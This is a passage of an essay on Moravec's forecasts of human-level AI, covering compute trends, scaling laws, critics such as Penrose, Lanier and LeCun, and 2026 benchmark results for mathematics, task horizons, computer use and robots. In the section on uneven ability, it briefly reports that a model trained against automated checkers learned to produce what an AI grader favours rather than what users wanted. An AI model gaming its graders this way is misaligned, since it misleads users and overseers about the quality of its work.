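This history fits his premise, but other things changed along with the hardware. His own example, Carnegie Mellon's 1992 speech recognition system Sphinx II, learned from hundreds of hours of recordings of thousands of speakers. Without those recordings, a faster computer would have had little to learn from.

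He also had an argument for why nobody would need a theory of intelligence first. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, pointed out that evolution produced human minds in small steps, without insight, through a long line of animals that each managed to survive. He thought engineers could do the same with robots that each managed to sell. Around 1950 the psychologist William Grey Walter built wheeled "tortoises" that steered towards a light, which Moravec compared to bacteria. In 1980 a robot cart at Stanford took five hours to cross 30 metres of obstacles, about as well as a slug. Robots of 2000, with 1,000 MIPS, could map a room in three dimensions and had roughly the brainpower of a guppy. He expected four more generations:

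| Generation | Computing power | Comparable animal | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, about 2010 | 5,000 MIPS | lizard | carries out programs for simple chores |
| Second | 100,000 MIPS | mouse | learns from signals of success and failure |
| Third | 5 million MIPS | monkey | rehearses actions in a simulated world |
| Fourth | 100 million MIPS | human | reasons about that simulated world |

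Evolution shows that intelligence can arise without a designer who understands it. It doesn't show that the process is practical, since natural selection took hundreds of millions of years and enormous numbers of animals. McCarthy made a related point in 1976 in reply to Moravec, who seemed to be arguing for neural networks on the grounds that animals have them. McCarthy replied that evolution may never be able to reach some good designs.

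### Moravec's paradox

In *Mind Children*, Moravec observed that computers could easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that giving them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old was difficult or impossible. This is now known as Moravec's paradox. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) compares multiplying ten-digit numbers mentally, which people find hard, with drawing a box around each cat in a photograph, which they find easy. Computers could do the multiplication in the 1950s but did not match people at picking out objects in pictures until the 2010s.

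Moravec used evolution to explain why seeing and moving feel easier to people than abstract thought. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and those whose senses failed them tended to die. The brain machinery that evolved for these tasks is huge and works unconsciously, so they feel easy. He guessed that abstract thought is less than 100,000 years old. It feels hard because people are bad at it, and a machine can outdo them with little computing power.

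He estimated that a person doing long arithmetic uses tens of billions of neurons to process about one digit a second. A brain rewired as 10 billion arithmetic circuits, each doing 100 calculations a second, would outperform the early computers a millionfold. Those computers had seemed immensely powerful only because people compared them with brains at arithmetic. A 1 MIPS machine took hours to analyse a single image.

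Moravec pictured human abilities as a landscape that computing power slowly floods. Arithmetic and rote memory lie in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. In 1998 he expected the water to cover the peaks within half a century.

In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (AI as Normal Technology, January 2026), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan rejects the paradox. He notes that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. Plenty of tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as judging how bright an image is, and plenty are hard for both, such as predicting share prices. Researchers ignore the easy ones because they are boring and the hard ones because they look hopeless. In the tasks that remain, what is easy for people is bound to be hard for machines, and vice versa. Narayanan also doubts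 that reasoning is a separate skill that is easy for machines. Early reasoning programs worked in closed worlds with fixed rules, like chess, and failed elsewhere for lack of common sense.

His point about selection is a good reason not to use the paradox for prediction, and the order of events since 1988 is another. Recognising objects is among the oldest animal skills and language is far newer, yet machines became good at recognising objects around 2012, roughly a decade before they could hold a fluent conversation. But Moravec was still right that vision takes much more computation than the founders of AI realised, and that their machines had far too little.

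### Whether thinking is computation

The physicist Roger Penrose reviewed Moravec's *Mind Children* for The New York Review of Books in February 1990. He complained that Moravec treated it as almost settled that a computer could do whatever a brain does. Moravec assumed that all thinking, including conscious thinking, is computation that any suitable machine could run. The philosopher John Searle had argued that a computer might simulate a brain well enough to control a robot just as a person would, yet not be conscious. Penrose went further and argued that conscious thought depends on physical processes that no computer can simulate.

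Only Penrose's view gives reason to doubt the forecast. If Searle is right, machines could still outperform people at every task, though they would have no conscious minds. Penrose found that prospect dismal, but he accepted that on Searle's view it could happen within Moravec's forty-year timeframe, by about 2028.

Penrose's case starts with problems that mathematicians can define exactly but no computer program can solve in general, such as deciding whether any given program will eventually stop. The laws of physics might involve mathematics of this kind, and the brain might use it. In *The Emperor's New Mind*, he added an argument from Gödel's theorem. Any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, but a mathematician who understands the rules can see that such a statement is true. Penrose concluded that the mathematician isn't following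 those rules.

The usual reply is that the mathematician sees this only by assuming that the rules are consistent. People can't establish that whatever procedure their brains follow is consistent, and it may not be, since people make mistakes. Nobody has found a process in neurons that a computer couldn't approximate.

Moravec (2000), in *Ripples and Puddles*, answered critics like Penrose, though he didn't name him. These critics saw that computers were superb at rote work but poor at understanding, and inferred that computation lacked some special ingredient. Moravec thought a lack of computing power explained the difference just as well, and he again cited the retina comparison behind his estimate for the brain.

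Penrose made a better practical point about the word "equivalent". A general-purpose computer that could do everything a spider does could also do vastly more, including scientific calculations. Moravec partly agreed, since he thought a universal machine might need ten or more times the resources of a specialised one. A single date for "human equivalence" is therefore misleading, because a machine that matches people at its weakest skill will be far ahead of them at others.

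### Whether software keeps up

Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, accepted in *ONE HALF A MANIFESTO* (Lanier, 2000) that hardware would keep improving but argued that software would not. His laptop from ten years earlier had taken about an hour to index its files for searching, while his new one, though much faster in every respect, took all night. Larger collections of data often need disproportionately more work, and disk capacity had grown faster than the speed of the connections to the disks. Programs were also "brittle", meaning one small fault could stop a whole program. Each new layer of code had to work around the faults and quirks of older layers.

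Lanier admitted that speech recognition and translation had improved. He thought the most important question for forecasts like Moravec's was whether software is unwieldy by nature or because people write it badly.

Ray Kurzweil (2001) replied the following year in *ONE HALF OF AN ARGUMENT*. He agreed that hardware was necessary but not sufficient. He estimated that software developers' productivity doubled about every six years, while computing power per dollar doubled every year. In 1985, $5,000 bought a speech recogniser with a vocabulary of 1,000 words that needed three hours of training. By 2001, $50 bought one with 100,000 words that needed five minutes. Doubling every six years would give only a sixfold gain over those 16 years, so most of the improvement must have come from faster hardware and from programs that learned from data.

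Kurzweil's better answer drew on his work in pattern recognition, where programs such as neural networks adjust themselves to examples. Such a system can become more complicated without anyone writing more rules, so it needn't become more brittle. He expected the methods to come from studying the brain and thought detailed models of its several hundred regions would exist within thirty years. He was right about learning, but later programs have drawn rather little on detailed brain models.

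Peter Kassan, another computer scientist, thought neither hardware nor learning would help. In *A.I. Gone Awry* (2006), he wrote that even with unlimited computing power and storage, nobody would know what to do with them because the programs did not exist. He calculated that a simulation of the brain's cortex with one line of code for each synapse would be 25 million times as long as Microsoft Windows and contain about 20 trillion errors. He wrote that typical neural networks had 64 inputs, a similar number of hidden units and at most 17 million connections, although a network with that layout has only about 12,000 connections.

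The calculation about Windows fails because nobody writes a neural network's connections by hand. Kassan noticed that the program might be simple and all the complexity might lie in its data. He dismissed this distinction as unimportant, but it turned out to matter a great deal. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion learned numbers, and the code that trained it was tiny by comparison.

Kassan also used a pair of sentences by the computer scientist Terry Winograd to argue that machines couldn't handle language. In one, a committee denies a group a parade permit because "they" advocated violence, and in the other because "they" feared it. A reader needs to know about committees and protesters to tell who "they" are, and Kassan thought this could require unlimited knowledge of the world. By 2019 a neural network could answer about 90% of a standard set of such puzzles. His objection that neural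 networks are hard to test and fix has held up better. Engineers test ordinary software against a specification, but a network that learns from examples has none, and when it makes a mistake there is no single faulty line to correct.

### Old methods on new hardware

A neural network consists of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by some of the network's parameters, adds up the results and passes a signal on. During training, backpropagation calculates how much each parameter contributed to an error and adjusts it slightly to reduce the error. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made this method widely known in 1986. By 1989 Yann LeCun, then at Bell Labs, was using it to read handwritten digits with a convolutional network, which checks every part of an image for the same small patterns. His 1998 version had about 60,000 parameters, and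 banks used such networks to read cheques.

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a similar but much larger network in ImageNet, an annual contest in recognising objects in photographs. It had 60 million parameters and learned from 1.2 million labelled pictures. Its five best guesses missed the right label for 15.3% of the test pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Training took under a week on two graphics cards with a combined peak of about 3 × 10^12 operations a second. Moravec's evidence on robot vision had extended only to 10,000 MIPS, roughly a three-hundredth of that speed.

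This is the best evidence for his premise. Researchers had the central idea for over twenty years, but it became dominant only when they had enough computing power. As Narayanan notes, the main scientific ideas behind this success existed before Moravec published *Mind Children*. But the success also required the labelled photographs that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues had collected. The winning network also used newer techniques that made large networks easier to train.

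Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), generalised from cases like this in his short 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Researchers in chess, Go, speech and vision had repeatedly tried to build their own understanding into programs. This helped at first, but in the long run search and learning, general methods that could use more computing, did far better. The lesson is bitter because it makes much of the researchers' expertise look wasted.

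The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days that the successful systems were full of human design. For example, designers build into a convolutional network the assumption that an object remains the same object when it moves across the picture. Sutton's pattern is real, but Brooks was right that somebody still has to find the general method. In 2025 Sutton denied that language models were a clear case of his lesson, because they imitate what people have written and don't learn from their own experience.

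### Scaling laws

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a piece of text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the errors of such models fall along smooth curves as developers increase the number of parameters, the amount of text and the computing power. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained over 400 models and in 2022 published a formula that is still the standard example of a scaling law:

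L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The DeepMind team estimated the constants as E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the loss added when the model is too small and when it has too little training text.

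Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, about 6 × parameters × training tokens. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which takes about 5 × 10^23 FLOP. DeepMind then trained Chinchilla with a quarter of the parameters and nearly five times the text, using about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. The predicted loss is 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla, and Chinchilla did better on nearly every test. Developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they used.

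Ten times Chinchilla's training compute, divided evenly between parameters and text, lowers the loss to about 1.86, removing nearly a third of the avoidable part. The next tenfold increase removes nearly a third of what is left, so each further improvement of the same size takes far more compute than the one before.

Scaling laws let companies predict a model's loss before training it, which gave them a reason to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a single model. But the laws are fitted curves, and no accepted theory explains why they must continue to hold. Researchers at Epoch AI reanalysed DeepMind's data in 2024 and got noticeably different constants. The laws also don't predict abilities, so a developer can't use them to work out what loss a model needs before it can design an experiment or run a company.

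### Computing, data and algorithms

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Algorithms have also become more efficient. In a 2024 study of language models from 2012 to 2023, Epoch AI's researchers found that the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, an efficiency gain of about 2.8 times a year.

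Multiplying the growth in training compute by the gains from better algorithms gives growth in "effective compute" of about 14-fold a year. Over four years, training compute grows 625-fold and algorithms contribute another 64-fold, for a combined increase of 40,000-fold.

The growth in training compute has several sources. Computing power per dollar grows by a factor of 1.3 a year if it doubles every two and a half years, as Epoch AI found for graphics chips. The rest of the growth must come from higher spending, longer training runs and the use of numbers stored in fewer bits. The last column below shows each source's share of the total number of doublings.

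| Source of growth | Per year | Over four years | Share of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar | 1.3 | 3 | 10% |
| Spending, longer runs, shorter numbers | 3.8 | 206 | 50% |
| Better algorithms | 2.8 | 64 | 39% |
| Total | 14 | 40,000 | 100% (rounded) |

The forecasters of 2000 based their dates on computing power per dollar, which accounts for only about a tenth of the recent growth. Moravec had assumed that nobody would use a machine costing tens of millions of dollars to imitate one person. Companies now spend such sums, partly because developers can train a program once on very large computers and then copy it as often as they like, as Moravec himself pointed out in 1998. One training run can therefore serve millions of users.

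Algorithms have also improved much faster than Lanier or Kurzweil expected. Kurzweil's six-year doubling time was for programmers' productivity, which is a different quantity, but it is nine times as long as the eight-month figure for algorithms.

The estimate for algorithms is the least certain number in the table. Epoch AI's range for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, which puts total growth between 9 and 26 times a year. Multiplying the growth in computing by the growth in algorithms also assumes that the two are independent. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT found in 2025 that much of the measured gain appears only in large models, so a better algorithm may be of little use to someone with a small computer. Researchers also need computing power to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

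The table has no separate row for data because training compute already includes it. If developers split a fivefold yearly increase in compute evenly between model size and training text, the amount of text grows about 2.2-fold a year. Xataka's *El gran baño de realidad de Yann LeCun* puts a typical model's training text at 30 trillion tokens and reports Epoch AI's estimate that the internet holds about 300 trillion tokens of good public text. At that growth rate, developers would use all of it in about three years. Epoch AI expected this to happen between 2026 and 2032. Companies have responded by reusing text, generating new text with existing models and training models on problems whose answers a computer can check.

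### LeCun's objection to language models

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on neural networks. His own networks had to wait for hardware, but he denies that more computing will take language models to human level. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he left Meta to build "world models" at his company AMI and regards language models as a dead end. In September 2026 he told students in Paris that such models are not a viable path to humanlike intelligence (Alliancy, *Pour Yann Le Cun, "les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine"*, 2026).

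LeCun's main argument is that text alone can never produce human-level AI, because a small child has already taken in as much data through sight as a large model gets from text, and has learned from it how the physical world behaves. Yang (2026) gives the arithmetic in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, a Chinese news report. A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each, or up to roughly 100 terabytes, which would take a person thousands of years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, during which the optic nerves carried about 2 megabytes a second to the brain, also a total of about 100 terabytes.

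The two totals are nearly equal, so the argument depends on what the data contains. Much of what the eye sends is repetitive, and people who are blind from birth grow up with normal intelligence on far less data. But they also touch things, move around and learn what happens when they act, which a model trained only on text can't do. The objection applies less to current systems than to the text-only models of a few years ago, since many now also learn from images, from sound and by practising tasks.

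In Seoul in October 2026, LeCun said that language had turned out to be easy and the real world hard, which is close to Moravec's paradox. The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026) reports his examples that no robot can do what a ten-year-old can, and that no car can drive itself everywhere, although a teenager learns to drive in hours. He accepted that language models do well at coding and mathematics, where sequences are predictable. This is hard to reconcile with his view, reported by Xataka, that the models are giant memories that can't invent new solutions, because hard mathematics problems often require invention.

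LeCun's alternative is a network that learns an internal picture of its surroundings and predicts how that picture will change, without predicting every detail. Such a network would also need a great deal of computing power. LeCun therefore disagrees much more with the large AI companies, over methods and data, than with Moravec, who expected robots to need a model of the physical world before they could reason well.

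### A lifetime of thinking and GPT-4

Training compute can also be compared with the work of a brain. At Carlsmith's central figure of 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain performs about 10^24 operations in thirty years (about 10^9 seconds). OpenAI has never published the training compute for GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, but Epoch AI estimates it at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly twenty times the brain's total.

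How GPT-4's training compares with a human lifetime of computation depends heavily on the estimate of the brain's computing speed. At 10^13 FLOP/s, the training would equal 2,000 lifetimes, and at 10^17 it would equal a fifth of one. But for most plausible estimates, developers can now train a model with at least as many operations as a person's brain uses in growing up and becoming an expert. A shortage of computing power therefore no longer convincingly explains what AI systems can't do.

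GPT-4 was clearly worse than most adults at many things, so the comparison doesn't make it twenty times as capable as an adult. People learn far more from each example. Someone who heard or read 30,000 words a day for 30 years would take in about 330 million words, and 30 trillion tokens is nearly 100,000 times that. Brains also start with a structure that evolution took a very long time to find. Kurzweil estimated that the useful part of the human genome comes to only 23 million bytes, but even a design that compact can be extremely hard to find.

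### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used figures like these to forecast the arrival of "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her model estimates the compute needed to train such a system with 2020 methods. It lowers that requirement each year as algorithms improve, and raises the amount of compute a developer can afford as chips get cheaper and budgets grow. The forecast date is the first year in which a developer can afford the required compute.

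Cotra didn't know the initial requirement, so she took several estimates from biology, which she called anchors. The lowest was the 10^24 operations of a human lifetime. The highest was about 10^41, her estimate of all the computation done by animal nervous systems over the course of evolution. Moravec's plan of retracing evolution could require that much computation if engineers had to repeat the whole search. She put several estimates between these for a neural network that runs about as fast as a brain. For these, she used scaling trends to work out how many examples the network would need, and the results varied with whether each example lasted seconds or years. She gave these estimates most of the weight, the lifetime anchor 5% and the evolution anchor 10%. The resulting median date was about 2050.

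Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, argued in 2021 that this repeated Moravec's mistake. He reasoned that brains and computers use their resources so differently that the number of operations in a brain is a poor guide to how many a machine would need. The date would depend on methods that nobody had invented yet, so it could not be derived from biology. His criticism has more force against the median date than against the range, because a forecaster who knows nothing about future methods still learns something from the fact that evolution produced human intelligence with a finite amount of computation.

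The lifetime anchor has failed as an estimate for the methods of its time. The largest training runs passed 10^24 FLOP in 2022, and Epoch AI put xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, at about 5 × 10^26, but nothing like an industrial revolution immediately followed. Cotra assumed that chips would become twice as cost-effective about every two and a half years, which was close to the trend. But she greatly underestimated algorithmic progress, expecting it to halve the compute requirement every two to three years, while Epoch AI estimates eight months. Over six years, her rate gives a gain of about 5 times and Epoch AI's gives about 500, though Epoch AI measured text prediction and Cotra was forecasting something much broader. In 2022 she brought her own median forecast forward to about 2040.

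## Where do machines stand against people today?

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people would later see it as the first human-level AI. GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 18 November. These models solve mathematics problems that very few mathematicians could, yet OpenAI's researchers still have to check much of the routine work they give the models. Whether machines have passed people depends heavily on the task and on how reliably the machine must do it.

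### Learning an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player must work out what each action does and what counts as winning, and then win. The games require only basic notions about things like objects and movement, so training on most of the internet isn't much help.

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, tried the games on about 500 members of the public, whom it hadn't selected for puzzle skill. People can solve all of the games, though not every player necessarily solved them all. The human baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the players who finished it. It excludes players who gave up, so it is a bit better than a typical person's performance.

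ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The gap comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the Provider Adapter harness, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had wrongly expected people to remain more efficient in this way even after machines could finish the games.

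Which score is fairer depends on what is being compared. People remember what they have just tried, so the adapter is arguably closer to how the human players played. The Standard harness is the same for all companies' models, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to cope with it. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued for keeping the reasoning. The company was puzzled that its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol had solved an open problem in mathematics but did badly at simple games.

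Memory mattered more than thinking time. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", 34 points above its best result in the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that many news reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% in the Standard harness. When both models use the Standard harness, the score rises from 7.8% to 62.7%, still an eightfold gain between one model and its successor.

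The blogger thezvi lists ARC Prize's newer results for GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The model scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% without it. The adapter run cost $4,100, compared with about $18,800 for the September model's best run.

Machines now match people at learning small, self-contained games, provided they can retain their earlier reasoning. Unlike most jobs, these games have fixed rules and goals, and the same action always has the same effect.

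### Mathematics and expert knowledge

FrontierMath is a collection of original mathematics problems from Epoch AI, with answers that a computer can check. The hardest problems, in Tier 4, are at research level. The best model solved about 5% of them when the tier came out in July 2025, and OpenAI reports 98% for GPT-6 Astra. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch AI reissued the collection in June 2026 after correcting errors in many of the problems, but the corrections couldn't explain most of that rise.

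There is no proper human score for Tier 4. The closest comparison is a 2025 Epoch AI contest on a mixture of easier FrontierMath problems. Teams of mathematicians and strong students had four and a half hours. The average team solved about 19% of the problems, and all the teams combined solved about 35%. Given weeks, specialists would do much better on problems in their own field, but no individual covers all the fields in the set. Astra is almost certainly ahead of any single person on this kind of problem.

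Checkable answers make the test objective but also limit what it measures. It leaves out the work mathematicians do in deciding which questions are worth asking and, often, inventing the concepts needed to ask them.

Humanity's Last Exam does something similar for academic knowledge. Nearly a thousand specialists contributed to its 2,500 questions, which have short answers and cover subjects from classics to chemistry. The organisers kept a question only if the leading models of the time got it wrong, so the first scores, in January 2025, were bound to be low. All were under 10%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 37.5% that November, and newer models have scored higher.

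Nobody could answer more than a small part of the exam unaided, so machines passed individuals in breadth of knowledge some time ago. A perfect score may be neither possible nor desirable, because some of the official answers are disputed. FutureHouse, a research organisation, checked the chemistry and biology questions in 2025 and found that published research contradicted about 29% of the official answers.

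### How long a task can be

METR, a research group in Berkeley, measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes half the time. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, first timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software. They then ran models on the same tasks and fitted a curve to the results, which can be written as:

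success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^s)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and s sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, the success rate is one half.

The horizon shrinks a lot if the model has to be reliable. For Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model from the AI company Anthropic, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. Those two figures put s, the slope of the success curve, at about 0.58. On the same curve, tasks would have to be about seven seconds long for the model to reach 99% success. This extrapolates well beyond the data and shouldn't be taken literally, but it explains how a model can sometimes do half a day's programming and still be unsafe to leave alone with a short job where mistakes would be serious.

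Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, traces the 50% horizon from 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The uncertainty range for the 12-hour estimate is 5 to 66 hours, and METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy". To find a model's limit, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest ones available. Ajeya Cotra, who made the biological anchors forecast and now works at METR, gives two more reasons for the uncertainty in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026): the set contains few very long tasks, and METR more often had to guess how long people would take on them. When METR tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in the spring, it said only that the horizon was at least 16 hours and that its tasks couldn't reliably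 measure anything longer.

METR released a revised test in November with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that progress was fast and getting harder to measure.

Time horizons would be hard to interpret even if they were measured perfectly. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Above that range, difficulty rises steadily with length. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. This makes the early gains look less impressive and the recent ones more impressive.

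METR's tasks also differ from ordinary work in ways that METR itself lists and Witkin repeats in *Against the METR graph*: a program marks the results, no other people or agents are involved, resources are rarely tight and few mistakes do lasting damage. Witkin also objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. His conclusion that the graph shows almost nothing of substance goes too far, because models that do better on METR's tasks generally turn out to be better programmers. But he is right that a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can replace a worker for a day and a half.

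Figures from inside the AI companies are a better guide to real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents (models that carry out multi-step work with tools) finished 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting the kind of curve METR uses to both figures gives a 50% horizon (the length of task, in human working time, that the agents finish half the time) of a little over two hours and an 80% horizon of about a quarter of an hour.

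In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam got much the same 80% figure for OpenAI after adjusting for unclear instructions and faulty tools. His figure for Google was about nine minutes.

| Tasks and models | Length at 50% success | Length at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min |
| METR's tasks, Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | about 4 h |
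| Research work at OpenAI, October 2026 | about 2 h (rough calculation) | about 16 min |
| Work at Google | no figure | about 9 min |

Naam calculates that projections from METR's test exceed the real 80% horizons by a factor of 33 at OpenAI and 41 at Google. Part of the gap arises because METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and someone who knows the particular field might be up to ten times faster. If the full tenfold difference applies, the messiness of real work accounts for the remaining factor of three or four.

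The success rate of OpenAI's agents on real-world tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October. However, Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that the company warned some of the rise may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate.

### Work that no program can mark

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the new METR tests that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

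Some OpenAI researchers described a similar weakness, according to Infobae. They said that agents still lack "research taste" and produce "AI slop" that people have to review closely before building on it at a larger scale. The researchers who handled the first stage of GPT-6 Astra's training said that people came up with all the ideas they considered central, and that models helped to implement them. That may change, as some described working out ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, and one researcher had no confidence that people would stay ahead in ideas for much longer.

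Machines and people can also be compared on cost. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test based on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that each 1% of extra speed takes people about $2,500 worth of work. It then let six models spend up to $10,000 each per run. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, gained about 1% and 1.5%, while older models made no gains that held up when checked. Agents were cheaper for small improvements, but people became cheaper once the budget passed a threshold of at most $3,300. The human figure is based on two interviews and an AI model's estimates, and the record the agents started from was already very hard to beat.

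### Using a computer

Most office jobs require carrying a piece of work through several programs without losing track of it. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* gives Astra's results on three tests of this skill. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can complete set tasks on a computer, Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which required it to automate a whole workflow.

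The first result isn't directly comparable with the 72% that people scored on the original OSWorld in 2024, because the two versions have different tasks. People who failed tasks on the original may still succeed at their own jobs, where they know the software and can ask a colleague.

The low score on whole workflows is roughly what one would expect if small errors add up. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects its mistakes will complete a 50-step job correctly 61% of the time and a 100-step job 37% of the time. People also make mistakes, but they tend to notice and fix them. A model that checked its own work better could improve a lot on whole workflows without becoming more accurate at the individual steps.

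### Robots

Robots are the present test of Moravec's paradox, which has held up better for hands than for legs.

Rough ground is no longer much of an obstacle for legged robots. In 2022 researchers at ETH Zurich reported that their four-legged robot ANYmal had climbed a hiking trail on Mount Etzel in Switzerland in 31 minutes, slightly less than the time recommended for hikers. It had learned to walk in a simulator, where thousands of virtual copies could fall without damaging a real robot.

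Factories were using about 4.7 million robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Most of them repeat fixed movements on parts that always arrive in the same position, so they need little of what Moravec meant by perception. More general machines are starting to appear. Figure, an American maker of human-shaped robots, said in November 2025 that its machines had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts over 11 months at a BMW plant in South Carolina. This work is useful, but it is only one job, and the figures come from the company itself.

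Homes are much harder for robots, because every kitchen is different and many of the things in it are soft, wet or breakable. The Norwegian-American company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 household robot, in October 2025. When a Wall Street Journal reporter tried NEO, a human operator was controlling it remotely, and the robot took about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher.

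AI models have become better at controlling robots since then. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 41% on the robotics benchmark Ember-0, where the previous best was 20%. thezvi took this as a sign that general methods and more computing are quickly overcoming the problems of robotics. That may be right, but a single benchmark is thin evidence, and a robot that succeeds less than half the time would be too unreliable to handle dishes. No robot on sale can take over the housework of an ordinary home, even though a model can now do research mathematics.

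### Why ability is so uneven

Much of the unevenness comes from how companies train the models. Reinforcement learning works well in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check an answer in seconds. It is much harder to use for training a model to choose a research direction, because the result may take years to become clear and experts may never agree on it.

OpenAI's data shows the same unevenness within a single occupation. Its agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing software to run finished models.

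Training against a checker can also teach a model to satisfy the checker. According to thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will like, which may not be what the user wanted, and most of the early users he heard from disliked the model. Staff at Every, a media and software company, tried it for their own coding and writing, and nobody switched back to it. People with hard mathematical problems were much happier. One said the model had finished a project he had been working on with another model for two months.

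Practice also explains much of the difference among robots. Simulators reproduce legs moving over rocks well enough for a robot to learn from them, but they reproduce wet plates and crumpled shirts less accurately. There is also no stock of touch recordings as vast as the internet's stock of text, so a robot can't learn to handle objects the way a language model learns from text.

Human ability is uneven as well. People are slow at arithmetic and superb at picking up a cup, so the human level differs by skill. Machines passed it in arithmetic around 1950, in chess in 1997, and in small unfamiliar games only this September. They haven't yet passed it in designing a useful experiment or clearing a table. The level also depends on how reliable the machine must be and which people it is compared with, since beating a random adult at mathematics is much easier than beating a professor.

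### Has human-level AI arrived?

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes Brockman as saying that in a couple of years people will probably look back and date AGI to "about this time", and that "it might be about this model". OpenAI's launch materials made no such formal claim. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, declared that AGI had arrived. Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) notes that he offered neither a definition nor further evidence.

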